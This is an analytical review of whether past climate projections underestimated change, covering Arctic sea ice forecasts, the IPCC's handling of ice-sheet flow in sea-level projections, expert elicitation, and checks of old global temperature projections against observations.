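Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The 2007 models projected the first such September anywhere from 2050 to well beyond 2100. After the record lows, a few scientists expected it much sooner, some by the mid-2010s. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) cite work by Wieslaw Maslowski and Peter Wadhams among the predictions of an ice-free summer before 2020, and write that these predictions look "overly alarmist" with hindsight. In September 2016 the ice still covered more than 4.1 million square kilometres, over four times the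 threshold (Nature World News, *Alert Arctic sea ice cover second lowest recorded data shows*, 2016).

These forecasts predicted too much ice loss. The forecasters had extended a curve, as Schmidt complained, and they did so when it was steepest. The ice declined faster in the 20 years to 2012 than in any other 20-year period in the satellite record. Stroeve was more careful in 2016, when she said there could be "some temporary recovery of the ice but we are not going back".

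### The next generation of models

CMIP is a series of projects in which modelling centres around the world run their climate models under common rules. The 2007 comparison used the third project, CMIP3. In *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations*, Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison with 56 runs from 20 models in the next generation, CMIP5.

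They also adjusted the older observations to match the satellite record over the years when the two overlapped, which reduced the estimated extent before 1979, particularly in summer. This lowered the rate of September ice loss for 1953–2011 from 9.0% to 6.3% per decade. Part of the mismatch reported in 2007 therefore came from the observations. If the same cut of about 30% applies to the earlier paper's trend, 7.8% per decade becomes roughly 5.5%. That is still more than twice the models' average, but it is about level with the fastest run, so the observed decline no longer looks clearly outside the models' range.

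The correction doesn't affect the satellite years, where the gap between models and observations remained. From 1979 to 2011, September ice declined by 0.84 million square kilometres per decade, compared with an average of 0.35 million in the CMIP3 models and 0.50 million in the CMIP5 models. With the same method of division, switching to the newer models was enough to raise the share of the loss explained by outside influences from 41% to about 60%, which shows how heavily the 2007 percentages depended on their central assumption.

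The newer models may have improved partly through better physics, such as how they represent pools of meltwater on the ice. But several of them began the twentieth century with rather thin ice, which disappears sooner even if the rest of the model is flawed. The newer models also agreed no better than the older ones on when the Arctic would first be ice-free.

Nine of the 56 model runs showed no statistically significant decline in sea ice from 1979 to 2011, although greenhouse gases were rising throughout. In these models, at least, natural fluctuations could hide the effect of greenhouse gases for three decades.

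### The slowdown

The observed decline then slowed. England and colleagues found that September extent fell by only 0.29 or 0.35 million square kilometres per decade from 2005 to 2024, depending on the data set. Neither trend differs significantly from zero, and the steepest 20-year trend was four to five times larger. The slowdown occurred in every month, and a reconstruction of ice volume also showed little decline after 2010.

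They searched runs from CMIP5 and its successor, CMIP6, for similar pauses, using only models with at least ten runs. On average, the models gave a nearly 20% chance of a decline as slow as the observed one. The chance ranged from zero in two models that respond very strongly to greenhouse gases to about 40% in others. Over these two decades, more than 85% of the combinations of model and scenario had an average decline larger than the observed one.

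England and colleagues observed less ice loss than the models' average and attribute the shortfall to internal variability. They conclude that this variability has been slowing the loss, and that without human influence the ice would probably have grown. In 2007, Stroeve and colleagues had observed more loss than the average and could likewise attribute the excess to natural fluctuations. Both calculations depend on the average being right. Models that responded too strongly to greenhouse gases would produce the same shortfall.

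Some independent evidence supports the natural explanation. England and colleagues cite several recent studies, using different methods, that found internal variability was at least as important as human influence in the steep loss of the 2000s. This is close to the 47% to 57% share that the 2007 paper attributed to human and other outside influences. If natural fluctuations sped up the decline by that much, a slower period afterwards is unsurprising.

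England and colleagues also consider explanations that involve human influence. For example, standard scenarios leave out the recent increase in northern forest fires. Adding the smoke to one model made September ice recover, but a similar experiment with another model seemed to produce the opposite result.

How long the slowdown lasts will help test whether natural variability explains it. The University of Exeter's *Temporary slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice, study finds* calls the slowdown a "temporary reprieve" and uses climate scientist Ed Hawkins's comparison to a ball bouncing down a hill, which can rise briefly but still ends at the bottom. In the models, a pause like the present one has nearly a 1 in 2 chance of lasting another five years and a 1 in 4 chance of lasting another ten. Multiplying the 20% chance of the pause so far by 1 in 4 gives about a 5% chance of a pause from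 2005 to 2034. If September ice still shows no decline by then, natural variability will be a much weaker explanation for the mismatch with the models.

A few researchers had foreseen that a slowdown was possible. Kay and colleagues showed in 2011 that the ice could grow for decades in a warming world, and Swart and colleagues found in 2015 that pauses were common in CMIP5 simulations. England and colleagues nevertheless think that "it would take a rather brave person" to have predicted a sustained slowdown in 2007 or 2012, after another record loss and while scientists were saying that the models underestimated the rate of loss. This sounds like social pressure to make the more dramatic forecast.

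### Winter records and the September of 2026

The winter slowdown has already ended, at least by the same statistical test. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, found that average extent in February and March fell by 0.93 million square kilometres between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year drop on record for those months. It recovered only slightly in 2026. Adding those two winters made the 20-year decline significant again, so the finding of "no significant decline in 20 years" is less robust than it sounds.

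September sea ice extent has stayed flat. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026) reports that the latest minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September, tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for the tenth lowest in the satellite record. The 20 lowest minimums all occurred in the last 20 years. Walt Meier of NSIDC, a co-author of Stroeve's 2007 paper, described this as a plateau well below the ice cover of earlier decades.

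The reason for the plateau remains uncertain. In Mongabay's *No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025* (2025), England argued that the oceans were probably responsible, because changes in the atmosphere usually affect only some months and the slowdown had appeared in all of them. The return of the winter decline weakens that argument somewhat. Linette Boisvert, a sea ice scientist at NASA, says increased cloud over the past decade has kept sunlight from speeding up the melt. Clouds can block sunlight only in the lighter months, so her explanation better fits a plateau confined to summer. A single year's weather also matters. According to NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026), the summer of 2026 was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean even though global air temperatures were at or near record highs.

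Fifteen more years of data suggest that the 2007 models underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice by considerably less than they seemed to in 2012. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, calculates that the typical minimum has fallen by 34% since the early 1980s. If 4.6 million square kilometres is typical now, the earlier figure was about 7 million, and the ice has shrunk by roughly 0.55 million square kilometres per decade. That is above the CMIP3 average of 0.35 million and close to the CMIP5 average of 0.50 million. The comparison is rough, because the model figures stop in 2011 and describe the September average rather than the lowest day.

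Brysse and colleagues published their paper in 2013, just after the steepest 20-year decline on record, so they compared the models with observations at about the least favorable time. Sea ice loss is still an example of underestimation, but a weaker one than it was then. The NASA article *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) mentions projections of at least one essentially ice-free Arctic summer before the middle of the century. If that happens, the later dates in the 2007 range will have been too late, despite the recent plateau.

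### Where caution could have entered

When Stroeve and colleagues called the models too conservative, they meant that the simulated ice responded too weakly to greenhouse gases, not that scientists were being cautious to protect their reputations. They did not play down the error themselves, but put it in the title of their paper, and Stroeve said in the announcement that summer ice "may disappear considerably earlier than IPCC projections". This is hard to reconcile with the least-drama hypothesis, although it is evidence from only one group of researchers.

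However, scientists build the models and use judgement to tune them, adjusting quantities that nobody can calculate exactly, such as how much sunlight melting ice reflects, until the model reproduces the observed climate. A modeller may suspect a mistake and change the settings if summer ice collapses early in a run, but leave them alone if the loss is slow and steady, because that looks normal. If modellers at many centres did this, their projections would unintentionally underestimate ice loss.

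Neither of Stroeve's papers offers evidence that this happened. The 2012 paper mentions tuning as a possible reason why the newer models matched the ice better. Modellers who tuned their models' sea ice after 2007 could have known how fast the real ice was shrinking, so a closer match with the same years is weak evidence of better physics. That knowledge could also have led some of them to overcorrect, though England and colleagues' results do not show whether this contributed to the high averages since 2005.

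Researchers also use judgement when they choose which models to include. In 2007 Stroeve and colleagues screened models by their average ice extent, not by how fast the ice declined, so the test did not directly favour slow loss. The 2012 screening excluded a model if more than 75% of its September extents lay outside the range observed between 1953 and 1995. This removed the Canadian model CanESM2, in which one run came close to an ice-free September as early as 2016. Four of the six CMIP3 models it excluded also had too little ice. Leaving out such models tends to make the average projected date of an ice-free summer later.

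The excluded models did not reproduce the ice that observers had recorded, which was a good reason to exclude them. Stroeve and colleagues also published the trends of the rejected CMIP5 models and conceded that nobody had yet found a robust way to choose which models to use. To find out whether caution affects tuning, researchers would need to see the settings that modellers tried and discarded. In 2012, even detailed descriptions of the sea ice components were hard to obtain for many models.

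## Sea level: the ice-sheet contribution left out in 2007

Sea level shows how scientists make these choices more clearly than sea ice does. For its 2007 report, the IPCC had to decide what to do about a process that the models handled badly, and it published its reasoning. With sea ice, nobody outside the modelling centres can see which settings modellers tried and rejected.

### The parts of a sea level projection

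The sea rises when its water warms and expands, and when ice on land melts or slides into it. Melting sea ice adds almost nothing, because it is already afloat. Scientists project the rise by estimating each source separately and combining the results.

Thermal expansion was the largest source of sea-level rise in the 2007 projections, at 70 to 75% of the central estimate, followed by mountain glaciers and small ice caps. Estimating the contribution of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets takes two calculations, one for the surface and one for flow. At the surface, an ice sheet gains snow and loses meltwater. Antarctica is so cold that warming brings more snow and little melting, which lowers sea level. The ice also spreads slowly under its own weight and flows to the coast, where it breaks off or melts. If the flow speeds up, an ice sheet can shrink even while it is gaining snow.

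The table shows the IPCC (2007) figures for A1FI, the highest-emissions scenario. They are in metres and give the change from 1980–1999 to 2090–2099.

| Source | Contribution (5–95% range of models) |
|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, surface | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, surface | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Recent speed-up of ice flow, held constant | about 0.035 (central estimate) |
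| Total | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Extra if flow speeds up with warming (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The range people usually quote from the 2007 report, 0.18 to 0.59 m, runs from the bottom of the lowest scenario to the top of the highest.

### Four options for ice flow

The IPCC had traditionally relied on models of whole ice sheets, although scientists had always doubted their accuracy over periods shorter than tens of thousands of years. In the decade before the 2007 report, researchers saw parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models indicated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to reconsider the ice sheet's future. If it disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 m over a few centuries to a few millennia.

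Brysse and colleagues describe four ways the IPCC authors could have handled changes in ice flow. The first was to use the models despite their limits and warn readers about them. The second was to make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all. The IPCC authors considered this, but the research was just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. They also considered presenting their total as a probable lower bound. In the end they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at close to its current rate, and warned that this might change.

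The IPCC's 2007 report combined Antarctica's estimated contribution to sea-level rise between 1993 and 2003 with half of Greenland's, for a total of 0.32 mm a year. It treated this as the result of the recent speed-up in ice flow and assumed that the rate would continue unchanged, adding about 3.5 cm by 2100.

The IPCC also calculated sea-level rise under two other assumptions. If the speed-up was a brief adjustment that would fade over the coming decades, the sea would rise by 2 cm less. If it was a response to warming, it might grow in proportion to global temperature, at 0.32 × T/0.63 mm a year, where T is the warming since the late nineteenth century and 0.63°C was its average over the years when researchers measured the 0.32 mm. At 4°C of warming, the formula gives about 2 mm a year. This would add 0.1 to 0.2 m to the top of the range, depending on the scenario, and raise the highest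 figure from 0.59 to about 0.76 m. The IPCC wrote that it could not judge how likely any of the three assumptions was or give a best estimate.

The phrase "left out" can therefore mislead. The IPCC knew what was missing, unlike the forecasters who failed to anticipate Minerva, and readers could add the ice-sheet contribution back if they went beyond the headline range to the chapter's main table.

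Schmidt suggests that scientists leave out what they cannot calculate, whichever way it points. The authors' choice fits this explanation better than an aversion to drama, because they left both alternatives out of the total, including the one that would have lowered it. But they also knew that the omissions were far from equal, since one would have lowered the total by 2 cm and the other would have raised it by up to 17 cm.

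### Best judgement or excessive caution

IPCC authors Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon defended the decision in interviews as their best judgement, and they had a reasonable case. The models did not work, the alternatives had not been reviewed, and coastal engineers soon use any figure in an IPCC report in their plans.

Critics, including Stefan Rahmstorf and Michael Oppenheimer, thought the omission set a poor precedent. In their view, the report's authors gave too little weight to evidence that did not come from models, and left readers expecting a smaller rise than was likely. Oppenheimer later co-wrote the least-drama paper, so it is not a neutral account of the dispute. Even so, he and his co-authors called the report authors' defence and the charge of excessive caution equally plausible.

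The rejection of the lower-bound option is the hardest decision to defend, because that option required no new science. The authors had already found much more room for error above their figure than below it. Also, the known causes of sea level rise from 1961 to 2003 added up to 0.7 mm a year less than the measured rise, and the IPCC acknowledged that this "may imply an underestimate in projections". Labelling the range as probably low would have made that judgement easy to see.

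### The comparison of 2007

When the 2007 report appeared, sea level was already rising faster than the IPCC's earlier best estimate. In *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007) compared the IPCC's 2001 projections with observations since 1990. The modellers could not have fitted their results to these observations because they did not yet have global sea level data for those years. The IPCC's best estimate was a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Sea level was following the upper limit of the projected range, a limit the IPCC had set to allow for uncertainty about land ice.

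Rahmstorf and colleagues, including James Hansen, cautioned that natural variability over so short a period could explain much of the gap. They thought it was too early to conclude that sea level would keep following the upper line.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* extended the comparison with data up to 2010. Sea level was still rising by 3.3 mm a year, compared with a projected 1.9 mm. Air temperature, which had also been near the top of its projected range in the first comparison, was now in the middle. A short-lived fluctuation therefore seems to explain the temperature gap well but the sea-level gap poorly.

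This was a real miss, but it is weak evidence about the ice sheets. According to Rahmstorf and colleagues, most of the rapid rise came from thermal expansion and from glaciers outside the polar regions, and the ice sheets contributed a small but quickly growing share. Brysse and colleagues give the ice sheets more emphasis, attributing the miss partly to underestimated ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica.

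### Thirty years of satellite data

The IPCC thought natural variability might have contributed about 1 mm a year to the rise of 3.1 mm a year measured between 1993 and 2003. Without that contribution, the rate would have been close to the 2001 projection. But a temporary boost should have faded, and the rise has instead become faster. NASA researchers reported in 2024 that the rate had doubled in about 30 years.

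Older projections look more accurate against a longer record. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 paper in which Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues tested the IPCC's 1996 report. That report's most likely figure for the next 30 years was almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm. In 2008, Pielke counted the same report among those whose projections were too low, but over the 30 years it was low by only about a centimetre.

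The close match was partly due to luck. The 1996 report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since its total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other sources by a combined 1 cm or so. "Spot on" therefore describes the total but not all of the science behind it. The errors cancelled over 30 years, but they may not continue to do so if ice-sheet loss keeps accelerating.

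The 2007 report did slightly worse. CSIRO's *AR4 sea level projections* (2012), a file from Australia's national science agency, gives the report's projections by decade. Interpolated to 1993–2023, they give a central figure of about 7 cm of sea level rise and an upper limit of just over 9 cm. The observed rise of 9 cm is therefore close to the top of the range, but the published figures are in whole centimetres, so small differences mean little.

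The ice sheets can account for most of this shortfall. In the 2007 table, subtracting the glaciers from the total for land ice leaves the two ice sheets with a net contribution of about 1 cm or less over the whole century, because extra snow in Antarctica cancels most of the loss elsewhere. In a presentation to the United Nations climate body, the glaciologist Chris Stokes (2025) put the ice sheets' contribution since the 1990s at almost 2.5 cm. He estimated that they were losing about 370 billion tonnes of ice a year, enough to raise the sea by roughly 1 mm annually. Brysse and colleagues had written that it would become clear only with time whether the 2007 decision would lead to an underestimate, and for the ice sheets it has.

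Projections from the IPCC's fifth report, in 2013, have done better so far. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared them with satellite measurements for 2007 to 2022, after filtering out most of the natural variability. The observations fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. Local projections were too high in some places and too low in others, but they tended to overestimate the part of the change caused by water and ice moving between land and sea.

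That is surprising, because other researchers had found that the ice sheets were losing ice as fast as the 2013 report's most pessimistic projections. Imdieke's *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections* cites a 2020 study that estimated their contribution to sea level at 12.3 mm between 2007 and 2017. Both results can be right, since the broader category also includes glaciers and water stored on land, and the periods differ. But they make it hard to claim that everything involving ice is still ahead of projections.

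Tide-gauge records support the IPCC's current sea-level projections for the next few decades. *Near-term future sea-level projections supported by extrapolation of tide-gauge observations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the trends at individual tide gauges to 2050. The results agreed with the main projections in the IPCC's sixth report (2021) at 96% of locations. Extrapolation can show that a projection is consistent with past trends, but it cannot anticipate a change in how an ice sheet behaves. *Cryosphere Capsules*, published by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, a group that campaigns on ice loss, summarises an April 2026 paper warning that models still miss some ice-sheet processes and that projections may therefore be too low.

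### How the upper figures moved

Most of the disagreement is about sea level at the end of the century. Those projections can't be checked against observations yet, so for now they can only be judged by how the IPCC has revised them. The highest rise for 2100 in its main projections was 0.59 m in 2007 and a little under 1 m in 2013. A special report on the ocean and ice raised it to 1.1 m in 2019, and the sixth assessment lowered it to about 1 m in 2021.

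These figures are not strictly comparable because the scenarios, the baseline years and the meaning of the range all changed. The 2007 range covered 90% of the spread of model results. The 2013 range was a "likely" range, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the sea would rise above it. The increase between the two reports was therefore larger than it looks.

The revision test works differently for the upper limit of a range, because a forecaster's range should usually narrow as she learns, which lowers the upper limit. If the upper limit rises sharply instead, the earlier range was either too narrow or centred too low. The IPCC narrowed its ranges in 2007, and the upper limit for every scenario was lower than in 2001. By 2013 the upper limit had risen by about 0.4 m.

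The central figure also rose, from about 0.43 m in the middle of the highest 2007 range to about 0.7 m for high emissions in the 2013 report. On the blog RealClimate, Rahmstorf called the new projections "much higher and more credible". Slangen and Palmer (2024) found good agreement between the medians in the 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports.

The sea-level projections underwent one large correction, followed by small changes in both directions. If caution were lowering every assessment, the upward revisions should have continued, but the main projections have not moved upward since 2019. The correction is also weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests, because the 2007 report had disclosed the omission. Its allowance for faster ice flow would have covered about two fifths of the later increase in the upper figure.

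In its sixth report, the IPCC drew a separate dashed curve beyond its main range for ice-sheet processes that it considered unlikely but could not rule out, and stated that it had low confidence in them. In the 2007 report, it had also left faster ice flow out of its ranges, but it discussed the possibility in the text and gave illustrative figures.

### Asking glaciologists one at a time

Jonathan Shanklin gave no numbers when he remarked that scientists' best guesses were more pessimistic than the published ones. Researchers can get some through structured expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists for their own probability ranges and combine them, giving more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers.

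For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 ice-sheet scientists at two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington and one near London. The experts discussed the questions together and then answered alone. For each ice sheet, they estimated the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, surface melt and flow into the sea, under warming of 2°C and 5°C. They were also asked how likely one ice sheet was to lose an extreme amount of ice if another did. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%.

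The weights were based on 16 test questions, for which the experts gave the same kind of ranges. Experts scored well if their ranges were narrow enough to be useful and contained the true answers about as often as they should. Those whose record would have been very improbable for an accurate forecaster received no weight, which left eight experts. In the long run the weighting works as a proper scoring rule, so it discourages experts from either exaggerating or holding back.

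For 5°C of warming, the experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' combined contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. The 2013 report's median for a broadly similar scenario was 19 cm. When Bamber and colleagues matched the temperatures and percentiles more closely, the top of the experts' likely range was 94 cm, compared with the IPCC's 35 cm. With thermal expansion and the other sources added, the experts' median for the total rise was 1.1 m, with a 5% chance of more than about 2.4 m.

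These estimates are much higher than those the IPCC published in 2013, but they were made five years later. In that time scientists had proposed a mechanism by which tall Antarctic ice cliffs might collapse, and had observed further ice loss from Greenland. Bamber and colleagues name such developments as likely reasons for the high estimates. The comparison with 2013 therefore doesn't separate what experts would say in private from what scientists had learned since.

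Another reason for caution is that nine more experts were invited but did not attend, five of them because they did not wish to. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* also notes that answering test questions well does not guarantee good judgement about an ice-sheet collapse that nobody has ever observed, and that experts tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence would mean the true range is wider still, but it gives no reason to move the median up or down.

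Bamber and Willy Aspinall had put similar questions to ice-sheet experts in 2012, only a year before the fifth report, which avoids the problem of dates. The experts' median was 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 95th percentile of 84 cm, for warming of 3.5°C. The IPCC's median was 19 cm, for greater warming of about 4.3°C. The experts, answering individually, therefore gave a central estimate about 50% higher than the IPCC's.

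Halfway between the experts' 2018 answers for 2°C and 5°C, the median is about 30 cm, almost the same as in 2012, while the 95th percentile has risen from 84 cm to about 120 cm. This interpolation is rough and the questions had changed, but it suggests that the experts mostly became less certain, rather than catching up with a trend they had underestimated.

The 2012 result is the best numerical support for Shanklin's remark, although it does not show that any particular person held back. The people who answered the elicitation were not a sample of the IPCC's authors, and the IPCC relied more heavily on models. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal disputed how the organisers had combined the answers and proposed a different method. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied with a further analysis of that method in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

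## Global temperature: projections that were accurate or too high

Scientists have projected global temperature since the early 1970s, and they can check those projections against longer and better measurements than exist for most other parts of the climate. If restraint generally lowers climate predictions, temperature projections should also be too low. Brysse and colleagues judged them about right, but much more data is available now.

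### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic check in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. The main projections from the IPCC's first three reports brought the total to 17. They left the 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it. Gavin Schmidt, the critic of the least-drama hypothesis, was one of the four researchers.

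"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared 17 projected rates of warming with five temperature records, from the year each projection was published to 2017 or to the end of the projection. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

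Some of these projections failed because of their scenarios. To separate these errors from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, the imbalance in the Earth's energy budget caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. For both the models and the real world, they divided the warming by the increase in forcing from human causes, then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives the warming for a doubling, regardless of actual emissions. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Two of the others projected too much warming for a given forcing, and one projected too little.

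Correcting for forcing reduces the error in James Hansen's 1988 projection. He presented three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It had about 54% more warming than occurred, or about 0.31°C per decade if the world warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. But forcing in Scenario B also rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mostly because Hansen assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 0.31 by 1.27 gives 0.24°C per decade, which lowers the excess from 54% to 21%.

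Part of that 21% arises because the model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which rises more slowly. Allowing for this lowers the model trends by about 7%, to 0.23°C per decade in this example. The remaining difference is well within the uncertainty.

The correction raised the number of passes from 10 to 14, but it did not improve the projections' average skill. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Hansen's Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but the average over all 17 was 0.69 both before and after. Several models from the early 1970s scored worse. They were too sensitive because they left out the time the deep ocean takes to warm, and their forcing was too low because they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.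 These errors had cancelled each other, and the correction removed only the forcing error. Some of the extra passes also reflect how uncertain past forcing is, since a wide enough interval will include zero difference from observations for almost any model.

The 17 projections are also not independent tests, because three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and all are compared with the same temperature record over overlapping years. Still, a consistent tendency to predict too little warming would not produce four misses in one direction and three in the other, and Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error.

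### The IPCC's first report

Pielke's 2008 review judged the projections in the IPCC's 1990 report too high and those in later reports in line with observations or low. *Global Temperature Trends and IPCC* (Pielke, 2013) updated the temperature comparison and found that warming between 1990 and 2012 was 47% of what the 1990 report had projected.

RealClimate's *Model data comparison lesson 2* (2008) objected to the original comparison because Pielke had drawn one line for each report, although the IPCC had always published a range of scenarios. Emissions explain much of the gap. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that forcing in the 1990 projection rose 55% faster than actual forcing. Correcting Pielke's figure for that leaves the projection about 37% too high, but this is rough because the forcing estimate runs to 2017 and his comparison stopped in 2012. Over the longer period, the 1990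 projection passed both of Hausfather's tests. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers* (dana1981, 2012) describes another study that found the projection accurate through 2011.

Most of the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined assumed more carbon dioxide than people later emitted. Brysse and colleagues counted high emissions after 1999 as fitting the pattern of underestimation. Under the same rule, these projections count as overestimates, and the record looks even less one-sided.

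In the University of Colorado's *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, Pielke also noted that the IPCC's predictions had gradually increased as temperatures rose between 1995 and 2005. He expected the next report to raise its predictions if the following years were warmer than the 2007 report indicated, and to lower them if they were cooler. Forecasters who adjusted to recent temperatures in this way would predict too much warming after a warm spell and too little after a cool one, so their errors would go in both directions.

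### Models that warm too fast

The newest generation of models, CMIP6, is a clearer case of overprediction. Schmidt and Hausfather report in *Hot models and assessed warming* that climate sensitivity ranged from 2°C to 4.7°C in earlier models, but exceeds 4.7°C in about 30% of the CMIP6 models. Over the past 55 years, the CMIP6 models warmed, on average, around 25% faster than observed, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

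These models represent ice, water and clouds in more detail than their predecessors. But *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature* excerpted by Palm (2022), points out that improving one part of a model can change how strongly the whole model responds to warming.

Earlier IPCC reports used the average across models as their main projection. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that the sixth report instead made its own "assessed warming" projections, using observations to limit the influence of hot models. The results were close to those of the previous generation of models.

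Suppose seven out of ten models project 3°C of warming under some scenario and the other three project 5°C. Including the three hot models raises the plain average from 3°C to 3.6°C.

The *Nature* comment proposed that other researchers use a simpler method and drop models with an implausible transient climate response, the warming a model shows by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C roughly reproduces the IPCC's assessed projections.

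The IPCC gave less weight to the most alarming model results, which could be read as restraint, but it had a good reason, because the hot models that produced them match past temperatures poorly. The hot models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that modellers tune away dramatic behaviour. Modellers found that these new models were more sensitive than any in the previous generation, and they published the results anyway.

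### The slowdown after 1998

Warming seemed to slow down after 1998, and by 2012 the projections in all four IPCC reports were higher than the observed warming. In Pielke's comparison, the warming since 1990 was 91% of what the 1995 report had projected and 80% of what the 2001 and 2007 reports had projected. He used the warmest of the four surface records, so the others would have shown larger gaps. He also quoted a paper published that year, which found warming "significantly less than that simulated by climate models".

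The measured warming trend depends heavily on the starting year. 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, the warm phase of a recurring pattern in the tropical Pacific, during which the ocean releases heat into the atmosphere. Any trend measured from that year therefore begins at a peak and comes out low. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis that found the slowdown was never statistically significant. This is consistent with the paper Pielke quoted, because observed warming can be slower than the models' average without being clearly different from its own earlier trend.

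Assessments of the 2001 report's temperature projections changed twice in about a decade as new data came in. With data to 2006, temperature was in the upper part of the projected range. With data to 2012, warming was a fifth slower than projected, and with data to 2017, the projection was consistent with observations. A reviewer could therefore have concluded that scientists underestimate warming or that they exaggerate it, depending on whether the data ended in 2006 or 2012.

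### The heat since 2023

Recent heat raises the possibility that the projections were too low. As of the end of 2025, the three hottest years on record were 2023, 2024 and 2025. In KIOS's *Scientists call another near-record hot year a 'warning shot'* (2026), Robert Rohde of the monitoring group Berkeley Earth said these years were "not consistent with the linear trend" of the previous 50 years.

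Researchers disagree about whether warming has sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched temperature records up to 2023 and found only limited evidence of a recent change in the trend. Foster and Rahmstorf got the same result from the raw data, even with 2024 included. But when they subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation from each month's temperature, the acceleration was significant with more than 98% confidence in all five records they used.

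How fast the world is now warming depends on the method:

| Estimate | Period | Warming (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Rahmstorf, straight lines with one bend | since 2013 or 2014 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, smooth curve | end of 2024 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, human-caused warming only | 2016–2025 | 0.27 (0.2 to 0.4) |
| CMIP6 models, without the hot ones | 2000–2012 | 0.18 |
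| CMIP6 models, without the hot ones | 2013–2025 | 0.30 |

The third row comes from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster 2026), an annual update by a large group of climate scientists. The last two rows come from *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen 2026).

Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the higher figures because those figures agree better with simple ten-year trends. Their critics mostly object to the subtraction. Lenssen thinks the methods are generally sound, but points out that nobody knows exactly how much El Niño contributed and that the statistical tests ignore this uncertainty. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, made the same complaint in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. The result also depends on two very hot years, 2023 and 2024. Without them, the acceleration reaches 95% confidence in only two of the five records.

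*Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Hausfather doubts the underlying rate is as high as 0.35°C rather than 0.27°C. The climate scientist Michael Mann went further, telling CNN that there was no evidence of acceleration in the past ten years.

So far, warming has not clearly gone faster than the models indicated, which matters more for judging the projections than whether it has accelerated. Warming in the screened models speeds up from 0.18°C to 0.30°C per decade, and estimates of the observed rate lie on both sides of 0.30°C. Foster and Rahmstorf themselves write that the observations are within the models' range and that the IPCC's standard scenarios already include some acceleration. Hausfather (2024) reached much the same view two years earlier in *Why the recent 'acceleration' in global warming is what scientists expect*.

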